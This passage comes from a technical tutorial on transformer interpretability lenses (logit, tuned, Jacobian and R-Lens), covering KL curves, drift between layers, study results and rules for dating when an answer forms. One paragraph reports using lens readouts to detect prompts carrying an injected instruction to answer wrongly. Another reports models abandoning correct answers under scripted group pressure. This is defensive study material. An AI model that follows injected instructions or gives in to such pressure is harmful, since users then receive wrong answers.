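| 12 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
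| 18 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The value at layer 12 comes from

$$0.80\log_2\frac{0.80}{0.30} + 0.15\log_2\frac{0.15}{0.60} + 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.10} = 1.13 - 0.30 - 0.05 = 0.78$$

The curve rises from 0.70 to 0.78 between layers 6 and 12 because the lens prediction shifts from an even split to a higher probability for the wrong city. The curve need not fall at every layer. Entropy falls over the same layers, so a plot of entropy alone would look like progress towards the answer.

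By layer 18 the lens ranks Paris first, but the divergence is still 0.28 bits because the lens gives Paris a probability of 0.50 and the model's final output gives it 0.80. The remaining layers change the probabilities but not the order of Paris and London. A separate section below discusses which of these events counts as the answer forming.

Reversing the KL divergence, so that the lens distribution comes first, removes the rise, and layers 6 and 12 both give 0.88 bits. The standard order, with the final distribution first, mainly penalises the lens for giving little probability to tokens that the model ends up favouring, while the reverse order mainly penalises it for giving probability to tokens that the model ends up rejecting. If a lens puts half its probability on a nonsense token that has a one-in-a-million probability under the model, and distributes the rest as the model does, the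 divergence is 1 bit in the standard order and about 9 bits in reverse.

A useful reference line is the divergence between the final output $p$ and a uniform distribution, which is $\log_2 |V| - H(p)$ for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. In the example it is 0.70 bits, so the lens at layer 12 predicts the final output worse than a uniform guess over the three tokens. For GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, the line is at 12.6 bits when the final output has an entropy of 3 bits. If a layer is above the line, its lens distribution is a poor approximation to the model's output, though the layer may still contain information.

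The reference line also matters when a study compares two models. *Lngram* (2026) adds a memory for short token patterns to a language model and plots KL(final ‖ lens) with and without it. With the memory, the divergence is higher at layer 1 and lower at most middle and later layers. The paper concludes that information relevant to the prediction enters the network earlier. That is possible, but the memory might instead bring the same information into the output layer's directions sooner. Each curve also uses its own model's final distribution, so differences in final entropy can shift the curves. Plotting each model's reference line would show how large that shift could be.

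### Why the lens can work

Unrolling the residual stream from layer $\ell$ onwards gives the final logits as

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. If layer 14 writes a vector that raises the logit for Paris, the lens can detect it immediately, provided layer 14 uses the same direction for Paris as the output layer.

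Residual addition lets layers share directions but does not guarantee that they will. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist imagines a network that rotates the whole residual stream at every layer. This network could compute the same outputs as GPT-2, but multiplying its intermediate vectors by the unembedding matrix would give predictions that make no sense.

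The post gives two reasons why a trained transformer is unlikely to do this. First, each layer adds to its input, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to leave the input's directions alone. Second, weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights during training, favours many small changes over one large one. Four weights of size 1 add up to a penalty of 4, while a single weight of size 4 has a penalty of 16.

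Belrose and colleagues found some support for gradual refinement in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. They compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the stream would increase the prediction error fastest. At every layer, the cosine similarity was negative at least 95% of the time, so the updates tended to reduce the error. The similarities were small, at most 0.05 in magnitude, but far larger than chance would produce in a space of more than 8 million dimensions. The space was this large because the calculation covered all 2,048 positions at once.

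They also removed layers one at a time and found that removing any layer except the first barely affected the model's predictions, so the remaining layers could still use a stream that lacked one update. Both results make it plausible that neighbouring layers use similar directions. But small changes could add up over many layers, so the results don't show that the directions at layer 6 match those that the output layer reads at layer 24.

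### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

The first experiments used GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The largest has 48 layers and a residual stream of width 1,600. The main example text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

In the earliest layers the top token was sometimes nonsense, but it then tended to become a shallow guess, such as a word of the right part of speech, and later a better one. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer completed the word as "autoreceptor" before later layers settled on "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" at one point and a comma later, but the actual next word was "billion". In nostalgebraist's rankings, the model's final choice was usually near the top by the middle layers.

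Gupta and colleagues later measured the shallow guesses in Pythia-6.9B with a trained version of the lens. They found that after the first layer, the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with 33% of the final predictions. They explain that predicting common tokens works best when a layer has little information about the context. This explanation fits only some of the early GPT-2 readouts, since nostalgebraist also saw odd, uncommon tokens such as "Garland".

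GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so applying the logit lens to the embedding returns almost exactly the input token. The most surprising result was that after a single layer, the input token was no longer the top prediction and the lens distribution was much closer to the final output. The distribution then changed smoothly through the remaining layers. nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to look like the input, the late ones like the output, and the middle ones like a mixture of the two.

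Part of the jump came from the choice of measure. At the embedding, the lens gives very high probability to a token that the model will almost never predict next, so KL(final ‖ lens) went far above 30, the top of the post's colour scale. If the lens gave a uniform distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary, the KL couldn't exceed 15.6 bits. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested plotting KL(input ‖ lens) instead. Since the input distribution puts nearly all its probability on one token, this is roughly $-\log_2$ of the probability that the lens gives that token. It also jumped after the first layer, but by far less. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, which is high for a token there is no reason to predict.

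The model also keeps information that the lens doesn't show. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly at that position until the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the input token kept an unusually good rank through the network. nostalgebraist speculates that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later layers can copy them, but points out that this doesn't explain why the pieces of "GPT" faded in the main example.

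### Models in which the lens fails

The GPT-2 results didn't hold for several models released soon after. For GPT-Neo, an open family from EleutherAI, the lens gave implausible tokens until close to the final layer. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried keeping the last layer, so that the lens decodes $h_\ell$ plus what the last layer would add to it. This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues used this version on GPT-Neo-2.7B and still got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

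They found a different problem in BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, two small open models from 2022. In more than half the layers, the top token was often the input token. The input's quick disappearance from GPT-2's readouts therefore doesn't generalize to all transformers. For an early layer, the same kind of plot can show a guess about the next token in one model and the current token in another.

These failures are usually visible in the curve. If the divergence stays near or above the uniform line for most of the network and then drops sharply over the last few layers, the lens is probably failing to decode the earlier layers. It also helps to check the top ten tokens on a few dozen prompts. Tokens that are unrelated to the text, or the same on every prompt, suggest the same problem. Plotting the rank of the input token alongside the rank of the target can reveal the BLOOM pattern.

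A late collapse can also be real, because some answers depend on the last layers. The lens alone can't distinguish a real late collapse from one caused by the mismatch. A linear probe that recovers the answer from an earlier layer would show that the information was already present in a form the lens doesn't reveal. The corrected lenses in the next section address the mismatch.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that the logit lens still gives uninterpretable readouts at early layers in recent models. The lens is designed for pre-norm models, because the argument for setting later updates to zero requires the residual stream to be an exact sum of the embedding and the layers' updates.

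### Bias towards certain tokens

A lens can give sensible tokens and still favour some of them on every prompt. Belrose and colleagues measure this by averaging the lens distribution over many positions, averaging the final distribution over the same positions, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages:

$$\text{bias}_\ell = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell)$$

Suppose a data set has equal numbers of prompts about France, the United Kingdom and Italy, and the final distributions average to one third for each capital. If the lens at some layer averages 0.6 for Paris and 0.2 for each of the others, its bias is 0.21 bits. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the measured bias was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M differ by 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger.

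One cause of the logit lens's bias is that later layers may add a vector whose average isn't zero. The model learns to depend on this vector as a constant correction, but the lens removes it along with everything else those layers write. Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased sequence of readouts can't represent the beliefs of a rational observer updating on evidence, because those beliefs don't move in a predictable direction.

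With a single prompt, it is easy to mistake a layer's bias toward a token for an answer. If "Paris" ranks first at layer 12 on "The capital of France is", running the lens on "The capital of Italy is" can help test for this bias. If "Paris" ranks first there too, its rank on the France prompt is weak evidence that the answer has formed. Comparing prompts at the same layer is generally safer than comparing layers on the same prompt, because much of the layer's bias affects both prompts alike.

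Rana's study makes this kind of comparison by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The lens probability of that word stays near zero through layer 21 (counting from 0) and rises in layers 22 to 27. Rana interprets the flat stretch as showing that the model hasn't yet decided on a token, but the lens can't establish this, because the answer could be present earlier in another form. The difference between prompts where the model obeys the instruction and those where it disobeys is better evidence. When the model obeys, the forbidden word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls, but when it disobeys, the probability keeps rising. In the group with the strongest initial preference for the forbidden word, the probability ends at 0.22 when the model obeys and 0.86 when it doesn't. This final gap is partly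 a result of how the two groups are defined, but only a layer-by-layer readout could reveal the earlier rise and fall.

### Answers with several tokens or several forms

The lens scores one token at a time, but many answers are longer. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", a model may produce "New York City" as three tokens. At the last position of the prompt, the lens can only track "New", which also begins "New Orleans" and "New Delhi". Rana tracks the first token of each target, then repeats the main analyses on the 1,071 prompts, out of 2,500, whose target is a single token, and the main results still hold.

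A researcher can follow the rest of the answer by appending each token to the prompt and applying the lens at the new last position. Gupta and colleagues did this with their trained lens on factual questions that the models answered correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 on average. For three-token answers, the first token did so around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the prompt, and few words are likely to follow "New York". The three averages also come from different numbers of prompts (409, 846 and 924), so some of the difference may come from the facts themselves. A single curve that mixes answers of different lengths, or different positions within an answer, would blur these differences.

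An answer can also appear first in another language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that when Llama-3 processes Chinese text, arithmetic or code, the lens often gives English tokens with a corresponding meaning at intermediate layers. If the prompt about France is in Chinese, the curve for the Chinese name of Paris may stay flat while the English name already ranks first. Plotting both names would show whether the later layers are finding the answer or translating it.

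## Correcting the lens for changes between layers

In the running example, the logit lens ranks London above Paris at layer 12. The model may favour London there, or layer 12 may encode the cities along different directions from those the output layer reads. Suppose the output layer takes its score for London from a vector's first coordinate and its score for Paris from the second, while layer 12 stores them the other way round. The vector (3, 1) at layer 12 then encodes a higher score for Paris, but the logit lens ranks London first. A matrix that swaps the coordinates turns the vector into (1, 3), and the same lens then ranks Paris first.

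Researchers call this change in directions representational drift. A corrected lens applies one matrix per layer before the final normalisation. The two main versions are the tuned lens, which learns its matrices by training to match the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens, which computes them from the model's derivatives. They have different aims, so they can rank different tokens first at the same layer even when both are implemented correctly.

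### Measuring the drift

Belrose and colleagues measured drift in Pythia 12B by computing the covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ of the residual stream at each layer and comparing every pair of layers:

$$\mathrm{sim}(\Sigma_a, \Sigma_b) = \frac{\langle \Sigma_a, \Sigma_b\rangle_F}{\lVert\Sigma_a\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_b\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Two proportional matrices score 1, so growth in the length of the stream doesn't count as drift.

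If two coordinates have variances (4, 1) at one layer and (1, 4) at another, with no correlation between them, the similarity is 8/17, or 0.47. Adding a third coordinate with a variance of 100 at both layers raises it to 0.999, even though the first two coordinates differ just as much. This happens in Pythia 12B, where two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. With those dimensions removed, similarity falls smoothly as the distance between layers grows. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, which is a problem for the logit lens because it uses the final layer's directions at every layer.

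Covariance is an indirect measure, because a layer can add new content without changing how the old content is represented. A more direct test is to train a corrected lens on one layer, use it on another, and measure the increase in cross-entropy. Belrose and colleagues found that this increase was small between neighbouring layers and tended to be larger where the covariances were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

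### The tuned lens

The tuned lens has a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$q_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The offset approximates the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for drift between layers. Training minimises the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell^{\text{tuned}})$, where $p$ is the model's final distribution. Training therefore needs no labels and does not reward the lens for predicting the correct next token where the model gets it wrong.

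Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses as follows:

1. Take text like the model's pretraining data. They used one part of the validation set for training and another for evaluation, in chunks of 2,048 tokens.
2. Start every $A_\ell$ at the identity and every $b_\ell$ at zero, which makes the lens identical to the logit lens.
3. Run the frozen model and update only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. They took 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum on 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total.
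4. Compare the lens with the model's output on held-out text.

Training lenses for all of a model's layers took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. With $d = 4{,}096$, each layer's lens has 16.8 million parameters. A separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have 205 million parameters with a vocabulary of 50,000. In tests, these matrices took longer to train and often predicted worse than the lenses.

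These results are dated, since the largest model tested was GPT-NeoX-20B, from 2022. The main score was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, so 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave sensible tokens well before layer 21, where the logit lens had started to work, and its bias was far below the logit lens's 4 to 5 bits. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because training could make the tuned lens identical to the logit lens, so the size of the improvement on held-out text is more informative than the fact that there is one.

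"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lenses can help detect prompts with an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. The method takes the lens's log probability for every answer option at every layer of Pythia 12B, then looks for prompts where these values follow an unusual path across the layers. With one standard outlier detector, the tuned lens had an AUC of 1.00 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.61 for the logit lens. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the logit lens did better (0.70 against 0.64). A detector that used only the middle layer's activations, with no lens, matched or beat the tuned lens on nearly every task, so the experiment is more useful for comparing the two lenses than for choosing a way to detect injections.

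A tuned lens trained on a base model can often work on a fine-tuned version of that model. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Its KL divergence on general text was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna, and there was no significant difference on conversations.

The correction doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can explain closed ones, repeats a logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and finds little change. This check was exploratory and used one random seed and only some of the layers.

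### Whether the model uses the same directions

A lens trained to predict the output could rely on information that the model itself ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens distribution most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They removed a direction by replacing the activation's component along it with that component's average over the data. They then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream and measured how much its final output changed.

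At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction strongly affected the lens without also affecting the model.

They also checked whether changing an activation affected the lens's output and the model's final output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the activation's components along them with those from another input. The two outputs changed more similarly at later layers, and somewhat more similarly with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

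This is good evidence that the tuned lens in these small models didn't depend on information the models leave unused, but it doesn't establish that a layer represents the token the lens ranks first. If a direction encodes France and the model later uses it to produce Paris, removing that direction will affect both the model and a lens that maps the direction straight to Paris.

### The Jacobian lens

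*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens as part of an argument that models have something like a global workspace. The lens's matrices describe how a small change at layer $\ell$ would affect the last layer, and they aren't trained to predict anything.

Suppose someone adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then runs the rest of the model. The final vector at position $t'$ changes by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The entry in its row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of final coordinate $i$ with respect to coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$. Because the model is nonlinear, each prompt $x$ and pair of positions has its own Jacobian, $J^{(x)}_{t \to t'}$. The lens averages these matrices over prompts, starting positions $t$,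 and the current and later positions $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{(x)}_{t \to t'}\big] \quad (t' \geq t), \qquad q_\ell^{J} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

For a single position, the residual stream splits the derivative into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_{k,t} + m_{k,t})$$

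The identity $I$ in $J_\ell$ represents the part of the change that passes straight through, and the rest of $J_\ell$ represents the effect on what later layers add. The logit lens keeps only the identity, so it is the case $J_\ell = I$, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes. The logit lens and the lens that uses $J_\ell$ agree at the last layer.

The fitting procedure is:

1. Collect generic prompts. The original recipe, as Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, describe it, takes 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and skips the first 16 positions of each.
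2. For each coordinate of the final vector, backpropagate from that coordinate at all target positions. With ordinary automatic differentiation, one backward pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once, so each prompt needs $d$ backward passes.
3. Average over prompts and positions, and check that the running average has settled.
4. For a new prompt, multiply each $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$, then apply the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax.

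The Jacobian lens averages over many prompts, so it describes what an activation would generally make the model say, which may not be what the model says on a given prompt. It also includes later positions, so its top token may be a word that the model would produce several tokens later, or never.

The Jacobian lens also has no offset. A full linear approximation of the final vector would add a constant, as the tuned lens does with $b_\ell$. Without this constant, the lens doesn't correct for the average of what later layers add, so comparing prompts at the same layer remains a useful check for bias.

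### Unspoken intermediate steps

The two corrections differ most on prompts like "The capital of the country where the Louvre is located is". A model may represent France as an intermediate step before answering "Paris", without writing "France". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on such prompts, and they criticize its training objective as correlational rather than causal.

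Suppose layer 12 encodes France and the request for a capital, but not yet Paris. An affine map can use the first to raise the scores of French things and the second to raise the scores of capital cities. Paris gets both increases, so it ranks first. The map does in one step what the model will do over several layers. Training rewards this because it brings the lens's prediction closer to the model's final output.

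The unused copy of the country's identity, from the first section's example, shows another way the lenses can differ. A tuned lens at layer 10 could use the copy to predict Paris, because the two go together in the training text. Changing the copy wouldn't change the model's answer, so this prompt's Jacobian doesn't connect it to Paris. (The average Jacobian still might, if the model uses such copies on other prompts.)

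Skipping ahead is a fault only if the lens is supposed to show intermediate steps. The tuned lens is better for plotting a KL curve or measuring how well a simple map can predict the final output from each layer, because it is optimised for that prediction. The Jacobian lens is more suitable for finding a concept that the model uses but doesn't output. KL divergence from the final output isn't a fair score for finding such concepts, because a lens that correctly shows France will have a high divergence from an output that puts most of its probability on Paris.

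Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They add that the Jacobian lens gives a direction for each token that researchers can use in interventions, which the other two lenses largely lack. That seems a little strong, since Belrose and colleagues extracted directions from the tuned lens and intervened on them. But unlike the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, those directions don't each correspond to a token.

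### Comparisons with the logit lens

Independent tests of the Jacobian lens have had mixed results, partly because they measure different things. The most careful, *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), gave models statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", which require a model to find an intermediate entity (here Spain) that never appears in the text. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou then checked whether models that switched to the wrong answer still represented the original intermediate entity.

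Their score is how often the entity ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same figure for an unrelated entity, averaged over layers that they chose in advance:

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Jacobian lens scored only 0.03.

The choice of layers favours the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B, because the rule selected layers where that lens had already outperformed the logit lens on development examples. The rule for Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma did not use logit-lens results. The comparison also depends on the cutoff of 100. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cutoff, the logit lens separated the original entity from the control about as well as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly better in Gemma. So the logit lens picked up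 some of the same information, but ranked the relevant tokens too low for someone reading the top tokens to notice. Ni and Zou didn't test a tuned lens.

The Jacobian lens did much worse in *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner. It did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This may be because the main score, the rank of the model's own next token, favours a lens that predicts the output, and because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places ahead, which the choice of score doesn't explain as easily. Fitting the lens on 150 prompts instead of 30 gave much the same result.

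That post is useful for anyone writing their own code. It reports two quick checks worth copying. Setting $J_\ell = I$ reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched those estimated by making small changes to the activations. Skipping more positions at the start of each prompt improved the average median rank in early layers from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped.

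*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduces Gurnee and colleagues' main claims on Qwen3.6-27B. It concludes that the lens is useful but limited, and that its main use is generating hypotheses about odd behaviour.

### Errors from using one average matrix

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse what the average derivative approximates. If an activation $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and the final vector is a function $f(h)$, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

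$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression of $f(h)$ on $h$, so under these assumptions the Jacobian lens uses the slope of the best linear predictor of the final vector.

The two sources of error are curvature and a non-Gaussian distribution, and $f(h) = h^3$ illustrates both. When $h$ is standard normal, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3, but because of curvature the linear prediction at $h = 2$ is 6 while the true value is 8. If $h$ instead clusters tightly around $+1$ and $-1$, its distribution is no longer Gaussian, and the regression slope drops to about 1 while the average derivative is still about 3. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, which helps explain why the lens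 is noisy in early layers. They combine the errors by adding their squares, which is exact only if the activations have been standardised so that their covariance is the identity.

The lemma might seem to settle the dispute over causes and correlations, since regression slopes are correlational. But it treats the final vector as a function of one activation, while in a transformer it also depends on the activations at other positions. Call those $c$. If $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian, the same lemma gives

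$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(f, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}}_{\text{regression slope}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right]}_{\text{average derivative}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The last term is the part of the slope that comes from the correlation between $h$ and what the other positions contribute. The Jacobian lens omits this term, which lets a regression draw on the unused copy of France. Gurnee and colleagues' distinction therefore holds even in the Gaussian case.

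Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. They refitted the lens using only the largest 20% of pairs and scored how widely the intermediate concepts appear in its top ten. The average score over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1. On the task with unspoken intermediate steps, it fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4, so filtering has no clear benefit for detecting such steps, which is the use that most distinguishes the lens.

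### Distance and looped models

An average can also hide effects that differ between prompts. If a direction at layer 5 raises the logit for Paris on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the others, its average effect is zero. Wang and Reid found that this cancellation gets worse as the lens jumps across more layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, after a jump of 39 layers, the lens's top token matched the model's in only 2% of cases.

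The lens still worked for some concepts at that distance. On a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the mapped vector ranked Italy highly, although the prompt never names it. Wang and Reid conclude that agreement with the final output isn't a suitable test of the lens over long distances. They instead check whether a specific concept ranks well above chance and whether changing its direction has the expected effect. The Italy result comes from a single riddle, so it shows that the lens can detect a concept across 39 layers, but not how often it does.

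They mainly studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of 4 layers repeatedly (16 times in their tests). In Ouro, a lens fitted to the final output gave mostly punctuation in the first three loops, while lenses fitted to the end of each loop gave meaningful content from the second loop on. In Huginn, a lens worked across only about two repetitions.

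Ouro's training lets the output layer directly read the vector at the end of every loop. In Wang and Reid's explanation, each loop decodes its content into token form and the next loop encodes it again nonlinearly, which a single average matrix can't capture. For any model, meaningless output from a Jacobian lens may therefore mean only that the target layer is too far away. Fitting the lens to a nearer layer can help distinguish a bad map from missing content, though $W_U$ must be able to read that layer.

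### The R-Lens

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, address the noise in early layers by changing how the gradient passes backwards. The model's outputs stay the same, but the fit follows three new rules:

- It treats the denominator of each RMSNorm in the residual stream as a constant.
- In each MLP, it treats the activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. SiLU, for instance, multiplies $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$, and the rule holds the sigmoid constant.
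- Where an MLP multiplies two branches together, each branch gets half of the usual gradient.

The function $f(x) = x \cdot x$ illustrates the last rule. At $x = 3$, the ordinary derivative is 6, and multiplying it by $x$ gives 18, twice the true value of 9, because this counts the whole product once for each factor. Halving the gradient gives 9. A lens multiplies a derivative by an entire activation, so such errors can build up over many layers.

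Blank and colleagues scored the R-Lens and the Jacobian lens by how often an intermediate concept appeared in the top ten tokens. The R-Lens had no advantage in the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, but it did better in every other model they tested, and its advantage grew with model size. One question asked for the capital of the country sushi comes from. After the word "sushi", the R-Lens ranked Japan highly at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did so at layer 14. On 30 such questions, removing the R-Lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. So at least some of the Jacobian lens's unreadable output at early layers is due to the lens itself and not to a lack of content in those layers.

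The gain may depend on what the researcher is looking for. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used lens directions to measure a model's uncertainty about its answers. It compared the two lenses on Qwen3.5, using versions that Blank and colleagues had fitted to the same data. The two curves over depth were strongly correlated, and the R-Lens was no better in the early layers. The measure combines the directions of many words for doubt and certainty, read at the end of the model's reasoning, so an error in any one direction may affect it less than it would affect a search for "Japan". The comparison used only one random seed.

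### Limits and fitting costs

All of these lenses score single tokens, as the logit lens does, so a concept with no single-token name can be present without ever appearing in the top ten tokens. The R-Lens has the same limitation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-Lens can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers, but uses the same vocabulary and output space.

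A single matrix per layer also can't reproduce the nonlinear steps in later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of an attention head whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. Such a head scores low with both the uncorrected lens and the tuned lens. The Jacobian lens includes the MLP's average derivative, so it may capture part of the MLP's effect, but not an effect that changes sign between prompts.

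Braun and colleagues report that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens works best in the last two-thirds of the network, apart from the last few layers, where activations mostly represent the token the model is about to produce. In the 24-layer running example, that would be from about layer 8 until shortly before layer 24. Outside that range, it makes sense to compare the lens with a linear probe before concluding that a concept is absent.

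The lens has to be fitted only once for each model. Wang and Reid fitted it for all the layers of Qwen3.6-27B on 1,000 prompts in about three hours, using at most three B200 GPUs. Far fewer prompts may be enough. Braun and colleagues write that, in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens fitted on ten prompts did better than the established alternatives, and that the suggested number in the reference code is about 100.

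Ready-made lenses can save this work, but they differ in ways that affect the results. The files in the Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* come from 25 prompts, skip 4 starting positions instead of 16, and use the second-to-last layer as the target. The public lens for Gemma-4-E4B came from the base model, so Ni and Zou fitted a new one for the instruction-tuned version. A published analysis should state which lens it used, the exact model, the target layer, the number of prompts and the positions skipped.

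## Deciding at which layer an answer has formed

A lens or a probe gives a curve across layers. To say that an answer forms at layer 18, a researcher also needs a rule for choosing one layer from that curve, and reasonable rules can give different layers for the same prompt.

### Four criteria

Suppose a researcher is tracking one token, such as the model's final choice. There are at least four ways to date it:

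1. First lead: the first layer at which the token ranks first.
2. Lasting lead: the first layer from which it ranks first all the way to the output.
3. KL threshold: the first layer from which the lens distribution stays within a fixed KL divergence of the final one.
4. Largest step: the layer at which some chosen quantity changes most from the layer before.

For "The capital of France is", the lens readings at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 give these results:

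| Criterion | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First lead | 18 | Paris overtakes London, 0.50 to 0.40 |
| Lasting lead | 18 | Paris still leads at layer 24 |
| KL below 0.1 bits | 24 | The divergence is 0.28 bits at layer 18 and 0 at layer 24 |
| Largest drop in KL | 18 | It falls by 0.50 bits from layer 12 to 18, and by 0.28 from 18 to 24 |

The readings are six layers apart, so "layer 18" only means somewhere from layer 13 to layer 18. The KL criterion would also give layer 18 if its threshold were 0.3 bits. The largest-step criterion would give layer 24 if it used the probability of Paris instead of the KL divergence, because that probability rises by 0.20 in the step to layer 18 and by 0.30 in the step to layer 24.

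The first two criteria differ when a token loses its lead. If Paris led at layer 10, fell behind at layer 14 and regained the lead for good at layer 18, its first lead would be at layer 10 and its lasting lead at layer 18. A token the model doesn't finally choose can have a first lead but never a lasting one. When the model gets a prompt wrong, the result therefore depends on whether a study tracks the correct answer or the model's final choice.

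The method also needs a rule for ties. At layer 6, all three cities have the same probability, so code that breaks ties by vocabulary order might report a first lead there.

### Individual prompts and averages

If ten prompts each switch to the right answer in a single layer, one at layer 11, the next at layer 12, and so on up to layer 20, their average accuracy rises by a tenth per layer. This looks like gradual refinement, although no prompt changed gradually. A sharp jump in the average is more informative because it requires many prompts to switch at the same layer.

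*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows that the layer at which an answer forms can vary widely from token to token. It uses a tuned lens to find the first layer where the correct next token is the top prediction, for 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. No layer accounts for more than 6.2% of the tokens. After "Abraham", the token "Lincoln" is the top prediction from the first layer, while in a prompt about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at the last layer.

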